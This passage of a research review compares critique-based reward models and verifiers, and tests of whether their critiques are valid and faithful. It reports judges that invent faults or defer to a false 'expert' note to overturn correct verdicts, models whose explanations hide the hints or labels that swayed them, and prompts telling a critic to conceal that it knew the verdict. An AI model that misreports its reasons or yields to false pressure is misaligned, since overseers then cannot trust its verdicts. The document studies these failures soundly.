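The verifier's critique marks the faulty equation as correct and rejects only the last step. It then solves the problem correctly, finding that John was 8, Jim was 4, and Jim is now 24. It names the last step as the error because the "Expected Answer" is 24. The verdict is right and the score is 0.0000, but anyone who used the critique to repair the solution would look at the last step instead of the faulty equation.

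This is the kind of critique Tang and colleagues warn about, since it depends on a comparison with the reference answer. In the Digimon case, the verifier could produce its own answer to compare against because the problem was easy enough. Answer-conditioned critiques may therefore do little harm on grade-school maths, even when they are poor explanations. They teach the verifier to solve the problem and compare answers, which is a sound way to reach a verdict as long as it can solve the problem.

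The habit is less dependable on harder material. In one MATH example, a solution correctly rewrites √53 as √(49 + 4), then wrongly splits this into √49 + √4 and gets 9. GenRM's critique again reaches the right verdict, "incorrect", but it rejects the first step because "√53 is a prime number" and the other steps because the first was wrong. 53 is prime, but its square root isn't a whole number.

A GSM8K problem about ice cream shows that a self-generated reference can contradict itself. A customer with $6 buys scoops at $1.50 each and gets one free for every two she buys. The critique correctly calculates a total of 6 scoops, but then gives the final answer as 4. The error was harmless here because the solution under review gave 3, which is wrong either way, but a verifier that relies on such a reference could reject a correct solution.

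These are a few selected examples, so they can't show how often GenRM's explanations are wrong. They do show that a verifier can get full credit in best-of-N selection despite a faulty explanation. The 91.7% and 87.8% figures measure how well each verifier chooses solutions, and answer-conditioned critiques can improve those choices without improving the reasons the verifier gives.

The gain can also be consistent with the steep fall on AIME that Kim and colleagues measured after training a model on guided solutions. Their model solved problems by long deliberation, which the training data lacked. Gemma-7B did not deliberate at length before training, its labelling model probably saw only a short worked solution, and GSM8K is a narrow set of problems. Each of these conditions made the harm milder in the earlier studies.

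### Blind critiques with a stricter filter

Critiques written without the answer in view can also produce a strong reward model if the filter checks more than the verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 such critiques to train ThinkPRM, a process reward model that judges each step of a solution as well as the whole.

The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have labelled the individual steps of model-written maths solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, received a problem and all or part of a solution and judged each step in turn. Khalifa and colleagues mention no reference solution in their account of this stage, so the critiques appear to be answer-blind. The researchers kept a critique only if it met three conditions:

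- It gave a readable judgement of every step.
- All of those judgements matched the human labels.
- It stayed under a length limit, which removed critiques that rambled or repeated themselves.

ThinkPRM's 1,000 training critiques drew on about 8,000 step labels. A verifier that outputs only a number, built on the same base model, was trained on all 712,000 labels. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM still beat that verifier by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems, even though both had trained only on maths.

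The human labels partly serve the purpose that a reference serves for GenRM, because they show which steps are wrong. But the labelling model never sees them, and the developers use them only to select among critiques that the model wrote unaided. A model as strong as QwQ-32B-Preview can therefore write the kind of critiques they keep without seeing the labels.

A filter on steps is also much harder to pass by luck. Suppose a solution has eight steps and one is wrong. A model that knows the solution is faulty but guesses which step is wrong will be right one time in eight. If it finds the error in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, about 8% of the critiques that pass the filter come from guesses, compared with 25% under a filter that checks only the verdict, if a guess gets the verdict right half the time. The step filter gives less protection when every step is correct, because a model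 that approves everything without checking will pass.

Khalifa and colleagues tested how much the stricter filter matters. They built a second training set by keeping critiques whose judgement of the last step matched whether the solution's final answer was right, which is essentially GenRM's verdict filter. This set had 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 for the filter on every step. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used each model to guide another model's search for solutions to MATH-500 problems. The larger, verdict-filtered set produced a substantially worse verifier.

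If both sets came from the same pool, about half of the critiques with the right verdict disagreed with the human labels on at least one step. Some of these disagreements will be errors in the labels. Even so, the result directly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that blind critiques are still poor after filtering by verdict, and it comes from a much stronger labelling model than theirs.

GenRM and ThinkPRM both improved on blind critiques filtered by verdict. GenRM added a reference and ThinkPRM added step labels, so it doesn't follow that developers should show the answer. The table compares the four possible combinations.

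| | Filter on the verdict | Filter on every step |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer-blind** | GenRM without guidance (filter presumed); ThinkPRM's weaker version | ThinkPRM |
| **Answer-conditioned** | GenRM | Not tested in either study |

The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't tell from their scores which improvement is bigger. Testing a reference and the filter together, which has not been done, would show whether the reference still helps once the filter has removed critiques that place the error in the wrong step. The reference might mainly increase the number of critiques that pass the filter, especially on problems that are hard for the labelling model.

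### How much did the blind critiques teach?

ThinkPRM's results are weaker evidence for blind critiques than they first appear, because its base models could already reason at length. Before training, many of their judgements failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or gave no readable verdict. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate judgements usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones often took 7,000 to 8,000.

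Training on the 1,000 critiques mostly fixed this. The smallest model gained more than 70 points of F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Much of that gain must come from learning to finish in the required format, which the model might have learned equally well from 1,000 answer-conditioned critiques. Khalifa and colleagues found that training on all 65,000 step-filtered critiques gave clearly better results than training on 1,000, which suggests that the models had more to learn than the format.

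The text of the critiques also fits what we would expect from the previous section. In a published example, ThinkPRM checks a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a small cube cut from one corner. The solution claims that the surface area stays the same because the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones. Before accepting this claim, ThinkPRM's critique questions it, visualizes the block, and considers another approach. GenRM's critiques rarely include this kind of reconsideration and go straight from each step to the expected working. Training on critiques written with the answer in view could remove this useful habit from a reward model that reasons at length. GenRM's result doesn't rule this out, because Gemma-7B never had the habit.

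However, writing critiques without seeing the answer did not prevent overconfidence. Khalifa and colleagues report that scores from process reward models of this kind can cluster near 0 and 1, partly because they come from the probability of a single word. Seeing the answer may make this worse, but it can't be the only cause. They also noticed that once a verifier marks one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong. The GenRM critique of √53 follows that pattern, so it too probably has more to do with how these models write than with the reference answer.

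### Step labels from a reference solution

A drawback of ThinkPRM's method is that it needs step labels. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, AAAI 2026) points out that many datasets have none, and that automatic process supervision is supposed to produce them. Worked solutions are far more common. SPARE's method shows the labelling model a reference solution and has it label every step of a response in a single pass.

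For each step, the labelling model first finds the matching parts of the reference, the question or the response itself. It then explains whether the step is right and gives a label, plus the type of error if the step is wrong. One step may match several steps of the reference, since two correct solutions often divide the work differently. In the song-writing problem, for example, a response might add up the hours and take the percentage in one line where the reference uses two, and the labelling model should not mark that line wrong for combining them. The prompt includes five worked examples of this matching. The method is meant to accept different routes to the answer, which are hard to judge against a single full worked solution.

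The reward model learns only to predict the label of each step, not to write these explanations as GenRM does. So an explanation that cites the reference can't teach it to cite a reference it will never have. An explanation can still lead to the wrong label, but its wording doesn't matter.

Llama-3 8B wrote the labels, and the reward models were fine-tuned versions of the same model. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 20 attempts. The verifier in the third column was trained only on whether each final answer was right. MuSiQue has questions that need several facts to answer, and SpaRP tests spatial reasoning.

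| Dataset | Most common answer (%) | Verifier with final-answer labels (%) | Verifier with step labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| MATH-500 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| MuSiQue | 19.7 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| SpaRP | 25.4 | 41.7 | 43.7 |

Step labels helped on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. On MATH-500, both verifiers did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Combining the verifier's scores with the vote gave the best result there, 24.1% with step labels, compared with 23.8% with final-answer labels. Step labels' lead grew to 1.2 points with 256 attempts. On MuSiQue and SpaRP, the same combination left step labels more than two points behind final-answer labels.

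The rival verifier learned from less detailed labels rather than from step labels written without the answer, so these modest gains don't measure the value of seeing the answer. Without the answer, Llama-3 8B would probably have labelled the steps less accurately, particularly on MATH, but this comparison doesn't test that. The references were existing solutions of good quality. Rizvi and colleagues expect errors in a reference to affect only the matching steps, but they leave testing this with faulty references to later work.

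The usual automatic alternative is to have a model continue a solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If few continuations succeed, the step is probably wrong. This method also uses the known answer, but only to check the continuations, so no model has to write an explanation that leads to it. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using it to get labels for their filter where human labels don't exist. It takes a lot of computation, though. Rizvi and colleagues report results competitive with such methods while using 2.3 times fewer tokens, and a manual check found that the two approaches make different kinds of error. Developers could use both where accuracy matters more than saving computation.

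### Blind critiques with no filter

Some reward models use unfiltered critiques written without the correct answer in view. Critique-out-Loud (Ankner et al., 2024) trains a model to write critiques, then passes them to a separate final layer that outputs a score. Zhang and colleagues predict that such critiques would be poor on reasoning tasks without a check for correctness. They base this on their argument about guessing and did not test it.

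The separate layer may make the method more tolerant of bad critiques than GenRM is. The layer learns from people's preferences which response should score higher, with the critique as an additional input, so it can learn to give little weight to critiques that don't predict the preference. The reward model of Ye and colleagues has the same protection, since it reads critiques but doesn't write them. GenRM has no such layer, and its training critiques always lead to the verdict that follows, so the verifier learns to score according to its critique.

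The filter's usefulness also depends on the task. For a maths problem, checking a verdict against the known answer takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip the filter. For an open-ended request, the only label may be a preference that people disagree about, so a filter would discard some critiques because their writer had a different but defensible preference.

### An old labelling model and easy problems

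The size of GenRM's gain depends on how often the labelling model would fail without seeing the answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model, got about a quarter of GSM8K problems wrong in a single attempt. If it also missed the real reason for a verdict about a quarter of the time, the earlier break-even calculation implies that about 16% of its filtered blind critiques were based on guesses. If the labelling model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem, showing it the answer would remove few guesses, and most of the 3.9-point gain should disappear.

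A current labelling model goes back to guessing on problems that are hard for it, so the reference answer becomes useful again. But the reward model's task is harder too. GenRM could work out its own answer to replace the missing reference because its problems were within its reach. A small verifier trained on answer-conditioned critiques of olympiad solutions may learn to write expected values without being able to get them right. The reference would improve the labels but make the explanations harder to reproduce, and we can't predict from the GSM8K result which effect would be larger.

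A more informative experiment would train one reasoning model on equal numbers of blind and conditioned critiques of the same responses, with the same prompt layout and filter, and repeat the training several times. It would report results separately for problems the reward model can and can't solve, and check whether the critiques find the real error as well as choose the right response. Until then, GenRM's results support showing the reference in conditions like its own, where the labelling model often fails, the reward model answers without long deliberation, and the problems are easy enough for the reward model to rework.

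## How can a sound critique be told from a justification made up afterwards?

Best-of-N accuracy can't reveal a faulty explanation like the one in GenRM's critique of the Digimon solution.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often invalid reasoning passes a check of the final answer. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. Llama-2 7B gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts in its prompt, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct solutions. GPT-4's judgements agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.62 on 100 samples).

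They then trained verifiers that output only a score, each on one of three sets of examples labelled correct. One set had valid reasoning, one had any reasoning that reached the right answer, and one had wrong solutions with the right answer pasted on the end. Each verifier chose among five solutions per question, only one of which had valid reasoning. The verifier trained on valid reasoning picked the valid solution most often, while the one trained on pasted answers did little better than chance.

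The REPS method uses Llama-2 to compare the reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer, in a knockout tournament, and trains the verifier on the winners. The table compares REPS with ordinary training on final answers. DROP tests reading comprehension and ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge.

| Dataset | Picked the valid reasoning: ordinary training (%) | Picked the valid reasoning: REPS (%) | Right final answer: ordinary training (%) | Right final answer: REPS (%) |
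|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| DROP | 36.0 | 40.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| StrategyQA | 30.1 | 39.0 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

On StrategyQA, the two verifiers look identical if you check only the answers, but one is nine points better at recognising sound reasoning. In the tournament, Llama-2 was biased towards longer reasoning, and extra rounds of comparison made the results worse.

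Five tests examine critiques more directly. Each can find some of the three faults and miss others.

| Test | Invalid critiques | Irreproducible critiques | Unfaithful critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the named error with human step labels | Found if they blame the wrong step | Missed | Missed |
| Give the writer a false label or reference | Shows how readily the writer invents faults | Missed | Shows whether the verdict follows the label |
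| Have a second model confirm each claim | Found | Found if the second model is no stronger than the reward model | Missed |
| Search the text for the hidden answer | Missed | Found if the text gives them away | Found if the text gives them away |
| Change the critique and see if the verdict changes | Missed | Missed | Found |

### Does the critique blame the right step?

One test is to compare the step a critique blames with human labels of which steps are right. For the response about Carol, the labels would mark the recording time and the 7.5-hour total as right and the final division as wrong. The critique about mixed units would therefore pass, and the one about double counting would fail because it blames the total. The same comparison would catch GenRM's critique of the Digimon solution. ProcessBench tests models this way by asking them to find the first wrong step in each solution.

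The labels mark which step is wrong but not why. A critique that blames the last step for dividing by 7.5 hours instead of 4 would pass a check against the labels, even though its reason is false. A critique that says "Editing should come to 20% of the total, so the last step is wrong" would also pass, though a model might be unable to write it without seeing the reference.

Open-ended responses have no steps to label, but people can list the reasons for their preferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to split experts' written explanations into separate points, and kept examples with three to seven. Each model under test gave its five main reasons before its verdict. Another language model matched these with the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The score, which they call rationale consistency, is the average share of the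 experts' points that the model found:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, |*R<sub>k</sub>*| is the number of expert points for example *k*, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is the total matching score, with partial matches allowed.

One example asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's matched none, because it praised B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length.

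The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. A critique with a low score may still be valid, since a model can find a real fault that the experts didn't mention. Two different matching models gave nearly the same scores, so the method is consistent, but people might match the reasons differently.

In maths, models seldom reach right answers through bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues found many flawed critiques behind correct preference verdicts but almost no such mismatch when the same kinds of model solved MATH-500 problems. A critique of a maths solution, however, ends in one of only two verdicts, so a model can reach the correct one with flawed reasoning. The critique's reasons therefore need checking as much as those behind a preference.

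### Rewarding only the verdict

A reward model that writes sound critiques at first can stop doing so in later training. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the reasons matched the experts' points, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing.

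Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211, while the combined reward raised it to 0.372. On creative writing, which the second group of experts had annotated, consistency was 0.239 before training, 0.168 with the verdict-only reward and 0.253 with the combined reward. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the model's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Such reasons almost disappeared with the combined reward.

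The combined reward improved the models' verdicts as well as their reasons. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Part of the gain comes from the extra information in the experts' reasons, which their choices alone don't provide.

These models were not shown a reference answer, so even developers who hide the answer need to recheck the reward model's critiques after reinforcement learning.

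### Give a false label to a correct response

A correct response has no error, so any error a critique names in it is false. To test a labelling model, developers can take a response that correctly reaches 20% for Carol, tell the model that the answer is 12% or that the response is wrong, and count the critiques that name an error. They should repeat the count without the false information, because a model that hasn't been shown the answer sometimes finds imaginary errors too. Lee and colleagues swapped references and counted verdicts, whereas this test is based on the reasons in the critiques.

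*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on four judges of AI agents' work. The judges could inspect files, query databases and run code. Each judge assessed a piece of work three times without outside opinion, then three times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

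Some judges invented faults to support the new verdict. In one task, an agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, then failed the work on the theory that the real checker would look in another directory. Another task required three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the agent had written them, then lowered the score because two were not "meaningful", which the task didn't require.

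Plain deference was more common with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to a panel of three language models, these judges reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 67% (Sonnet) and 75% (Opus) of the verdicts they wrongly changed. One judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records correctly, then wrote that it deferred to the expert. Step labels easily catch such a critique because it names no faulty step. An invented requirement is harder to catch because it reads like an ordinary complaint.

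A false label of "correct" can make a judge check less. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own 12-row table instead. Without any note about the outcome, the judge made 30 checks, found the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. Given a false note that the work was finished, it made 11 checks and rated the work 95% complete. A labelling model that is told a response is correct might likewise approve bad reasoning behind a right answer.

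False information also had far more influence on Sonnet 4.6 when it was worded as a statement that a fault was present than as a request to check for one. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut the share of right verdicts that were overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. A similar warning could therefore make a labelling model less able to use true labels.

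These judges received an expert's supposed verdict on long agent tasks, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to critiques of maths solutions written with the reference answer shown. The test also measures how far a writer will go to defend a false verdict. When the verdict is true, the writer has a real fault to find and probably less need to invent one.

### Can a second model confirm the claims?

Developers can split a critique into separate claims, remove the verdict, and ask a second model to check each claim against the question and the response. For the critique about mixed units, the second model can confirm that 90 is in minutes, that 7.5 is in hours, and that the response divides one by the other. It can also refute the claim about double counting.

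The claim that editing should come to 20% is true, but neither the question nor the response contains that figure. A second model has to solve the problem to confirm the figure. A strong model will do so easily and approve the critique, even if a small reward model couldn't have written it. The best checker may therefore be the model that developers plan to train, before it has been trained on any critiques.

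Brown and colleagues' results are a good reason to remove the verdict, since a stated verdict can sway even a judge that has checked the facts. But even without a verdict, a list of complaints suggests that the response is wrong. Adding some deliberately false claims to the list would show how often the checker approves false claims. The checker should also assess whether the claims, taken together, justify the removed verdict, because they can all be true without explaining it.

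The limited evidence suggests that models are poor at telling sound critiques from flawed ones when they judge whole critiques of open-ended responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and measured how often three models agreed with the labels.

| Model | Judging the critique alone (%) | Comparing its core points with a human critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 92 |
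| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 73 |

With 49 critiques, each figure could easily be off by ten points, but the gaps between the two methods are mostly larger than that. On its own, GPT-4o mini did much worse than random guessing, which could happen if it approved nearly every critique and most were flawed. Checking one arithmetic claim at a time should be easier than judging a whole critique of a chat response, though this experiment doesn't test that.

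### Searching for traces of the hidden answer

The easiest test is a text search for phrases such as "this differs from the expected result" and for values that appear without any working. For example, "Editing should come to 20%" is suspicious, but "1.5 / 7.5 is 20%" is not, because the reader can follow the calculation.

If a model's reasons don't mention a cue, that is only weak evidence that the cue had no effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues had six models choose between pairs of responses with invented labels, then swapped the labels. Labels dating one response to 1950 and the other to 2025 strongly affected many verdicts. Swapping them changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in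 its reasons.

Two models did mention the dates fairly often on the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On creative writing, the figures fell to 0% and 5%, although the dates still affected both models' verdicts. Searching explanations for such mentions may therefore work on one kind of task but fail on another.

Models that reason at length before answering disclose more about what influenced them, but mostly in the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards an answer, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a suggested answer. In a separate keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the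 final answers. Developers who can read the labelling model's reasoning should therefore search both the reasoning and the critique.

Young also cites earlier tests with lower figures. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. On 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A correct reference answer is a helpful hint, so labelling models may rarely mention it even without an instruction to keep it secret. The rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

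*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it omits a hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence. For example, a labelling model that knows the answer is 20% might look harder at the last step, notice the mixed units and reject the response because of them. Its critique would correctly state the reason for the verdict but leave out what prompted the closer look.

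### Does the verdict depend on the critique?

A more direct test of faithfulness is to edit the critique just before the model gives its verdict. For the response about Carol, developers could replace the complaint about mixed units with "The last step is right" and let the model continue. If the verdict is still "incorrect", it didn't depend on the complaint. A model that can see the reference answer would probably still reject the response.

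*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test needs care. The researchers inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let them continue. In one case the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models silently recovered in this way in 55–78% of cases on GSM8K and 41–59% on MATH500. They corrected the error openly in less than 6% of the GSM8K cases. This also happened on newly written problems, so the models weren't just remembering answers from their training data.

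Without inserted errors, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of all cases, partly because the reasoning was usually right. When the smallest R1 model's reasoning on GSM8K was wrong, the model still gave the right answer about 11% of the time. A blind critic's mistakes are also its own rather than inserted, so its verdict probably follows its critique more often than the results with inserted errors suggest. An obvious false statement may trigger a correction that would not otherwise happen, so deleting a reason is a gentler test than replacing it with an error.

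Developers can also change what the writer sees and compare its explanations. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models to compare two summaries with the same meaning, and varied the labels giving each summary's source. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. This figure is hard to interpret, because by the paper's formula it would mean that the explanations had nearly opposite content, and almost any change to a prompt alters the wording. How often the explanations leaned towards the label is more informative. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in 10% or fewer for the other three models. The study gives no margins of error.

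### When people rely on the critique

Developers could argue that training data doesn't have to be faithful as long as it is valid and reproducible, because the reward model learns only from a critique's text. This is a good reason to spend more effort on step labels and claim checking than on finding out whether the labelling model looked at the reference answer first.

The argument is weaker for the critiques the trained reward model writes, because people may use them to decide whether to trust its scores. Someone who reads that Carol's percentage mixes minutes with hours can check this and agree with the verdict, but they might also conclude that the reward model checks units. If it actually rejected the response because it had calculated 20% itself, it could miss the same mistake in a problem it can't solve. A valid critique is enough to support one verdict, but people need a faithful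 one to predict how the reward model will judge other responses.

The difference matters when developers use the reward model to train another model, which learns to produce whatever gets a high score. If the reward model's critiques cite a character count but its scores depend on an "Under 100 Characters" heading, the other model can learn to add the heading and ignore the limit. People who read the critiques would see no sign of this.

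When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a reward model only for matching experts' reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. When they rewarded it for both reasons and verdicts, a model they then trained with it scored 69.1% for creative writing on Arena Hard v2, a test of chat assistants, compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone. But even the reward model trained on both could have listed good reasons and decided on other grounds.

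Kawabata and Sugawara warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations could mislead people on tasks they can't check themselves. They didn't test this with readers, but a critique's validity offers the least protection on such tasks, because the reader can't confirm its claims. An openly bad reason is safer there, because anyone who reads that a judge confirmed all 200 records and then deferred to an expert can see why the verdict is unreliable. To rely on critiques for oversight, developers would have to test whether the trained reward model's own verdicts depend on its stated reasons, even if every critique in its training data was valid.

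## Which procedures combine sight of the answer with blind judgement?

The tests in the previous section find bad critiques after a model has written them. Developers can also prevent some by controlling what the labelling model sees and when. They can keep the correct answer out of the writer's prompt and still use it to score a finished critique, or to tell when a writer has failed on its own and needs help.

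### Telling the writer only whether the response is right

*Double-Checker* tells the model writing the critique whether a solution is correct, but doesn't show it the reference answer. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, solve maths problems, and the researchers compare each answer with the known one. The same models then critique the solutions, using separate prompts for right and wrong answers. Both prompts set the verdict in advance and instruct the model not to mention that it already knew the verdict.

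A verdict filter would be useless here, since every critique has the right verdict. For wrong answers, the researchers instead give the critique to a model that tries the problem again, and keep the critique only if the new answer is right.

On the response about Carol, the complaint about mixed units would lead a solver to 1.5 / 7.5, which is 20%. The false complaint about double counting would lead the solver to subtract 2 hours from the total and divide 90 by 5.5, which gives about 16%, so that critique would fail. The test works less well when the solver is strong enough to ignore bad advice, as DeepSeek-R1 probably is on a school problem. The paper doesn't report how often a second attempt succeeds without any critique. Critiques of correct answers go into the training data without a comparable test.

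The finished set has only 1,730 examples, including ordinary solutions, and it trains a model to critique and repair its own work. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 51.1% to 61.9%, while training on the same problems without critiques raised it to 53.9%. Much of the gain comes from GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. The original model scored 20.7% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may partly have learned to finish with a readable answer. Excluding GPQA reduces the advantage over training without critiques from 8 points to about 5.

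The paper calls the label "indispensable" for good critiques, but it includes no comparison with critiques written blind.

### Planting the error

A writer that knows only the label still has to find the fault. If developers create the fault themselves, they can tell the writer what it is. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its critic judges each action before the agent takes it.

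The researchers start from recordings of correct computer use and introduce an error into one action at a time. For example, the agent might type before clicking on the text field, click the wrong button, or stop before finishing the task. GPT-4o then receives the task history, the bad action, the category of error and its cause, and writes a short explanation. The researchers discard the example if GPT-4o's own judgement conflicts with the label. The resulting dataset has about 160,000 correct actions and 150,000 wrong ones.

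A planted error comes with a description of what went wrong, which a reference answer lacks, so the critique writer has little need to invent a reason. The mistakes that Xi and colleagues planted in maths solutions have the same advantage. However, the critic mostly learns about errors its developers thought of, and real mistakes may look different.

Rules for planting errors can also mislabel good actions. To teach recovery from mistakes, Wu and colleagues place the agent on an unexpected screen and count every action except "back" as wrong, although another action might also work. When another action does work, GPT-4o receives a false label and a supposed cause of the error. They remove the example only if GPT-4o objects, which it may not do, since the judges tested by Brown and colleagues often deferred to a supposed expert.

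During later reinforcement learning, the critic sometimes wrote reasons that supported an action and then rejected the action. The researchers therefore added a reward for agreement between the reason and the verdict, measured partly by counting words such as "valid" and "incorrect" in the reason. This reward discourages contradictions but can't detect a false reason that supports the correct verdict, such as the complaint that Carol's response counts the recording time twice, which agrees with the verdict "incorrect".

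When the finished critic checked the actions of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

### Showing the reference under restrictions

Developers don't know the fault in most real responses, so they may have to show the critic a correct solution and limit how the critic uses it. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* puts the student's response before the correct solution in the prompt, to discourage the critic from quoting the solution. The critic may list up to five errors, each with a quotation of at most ten words from the response. The whole critique may have at most 120 words, which leaves less room to recite the solution.

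The prompt is inconsistent about how cautious the critic should be. It tells an unsure critic to list every plausible location of the first error, but later tells it to report only errors it is certain of.

The researchers measured how often at least one quotation fell within five sentences of a real error. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B's wrong responses, which were usually about 500 sentences long.

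| Critic | Logic puzzles (%) | Easier maths (%) | Harder maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 18 | 21 |

Five quotations placed at random would land this close to any one error about a tenth of the time, so the two small critics did only modestly better than chance. GPT-5.2 did much better, but it still missed the labelled errors in at least a third of the responses, even with a correct solution and the information that the student's answer was wrong. Language models labelled the errors, so some of these misses may be labelling mistakes. No critic was tested without the reference, so the figures don't show how much it helped.

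The restrictions did not stop every leak. In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B lists five "errors" but describes each passage as correct, then copies the reference answer as its own. In another, it quotes its prompt's statement that the student's answer is wrong as if the student had written it.

The critiques in this study help to train a problem solver, not a reward model. In self-distillation, a copy of the solver scores the solver's attempts, and the critiques go into that copy's prompt. When the prompt contained only the reference, the copy's probabilities barely changed where the solver went wrong. When it contained GPT-5.2's critique instead, the copy gave lower probability to the solver's words just after the error. Writing a critique apparently involves searching for the error, which scoring alone does not.

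The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 50.9% accuracy. Adding a copy of the model that saw the reference raised this to 56.7%, and adding critiques as well raised it to 60.6%. When the model saw the reference and wrote its own critiques, it reached 59.3%, so even a weak critic helped. These runs were short, and they do not show whether the same restrictions would improve a reward model.

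### Evidence from running code

A critique writer can also get evidence by testing the response. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that judges each step of a maths solution with the help of short programs. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes the training critiques. For each step, it writes an analysis and a Python script to check the step, then reads the script's output and gives a judgement. The paper mentions no reference solution in its description of this stage.

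To label the steps, the researchers run 32 to 128 continuations from each point, as in the automatic method mentioned earlier, and calculate how each step changes the chance of reaching the known answer:

$$P_t = \frac{MC(s_t, a_t)}{MC(s_t)}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the solution so far, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the next step, and *MC* is the share of continuations that succeed. A step counts as right if the ratio is at least 0.8. For example, if 60% of continuations succeed from the point where Carol's total is 7.5 hours, but only 6% succeed after the response divides 90 by 7.5, the ratio is 0.1 and the division counts as wrong.

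A language model also judges every step, and the researchers discard the whole solution if any of the model's judgements differs from these labels. This removes about 51% of the candidates and leaves 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat all earlier process reward models with fewer than 72 billion parameters. With several critiques per step, it also beat one with 72 billion parameters.

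GenPRM can also run code when it judges new responses, so a critique that relies on a script's output is reproducible. But a script checks only what its writer thought to check. For example, a script that computes 90 / 7.5 returns 12, which seems to confirm the faulty step about Carol unless the writer has noticed that the 90 is in minutes. Discarding every solution with a disagreement probably also favours errors that are easy to detect.

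### A hint that the trained critic won't have

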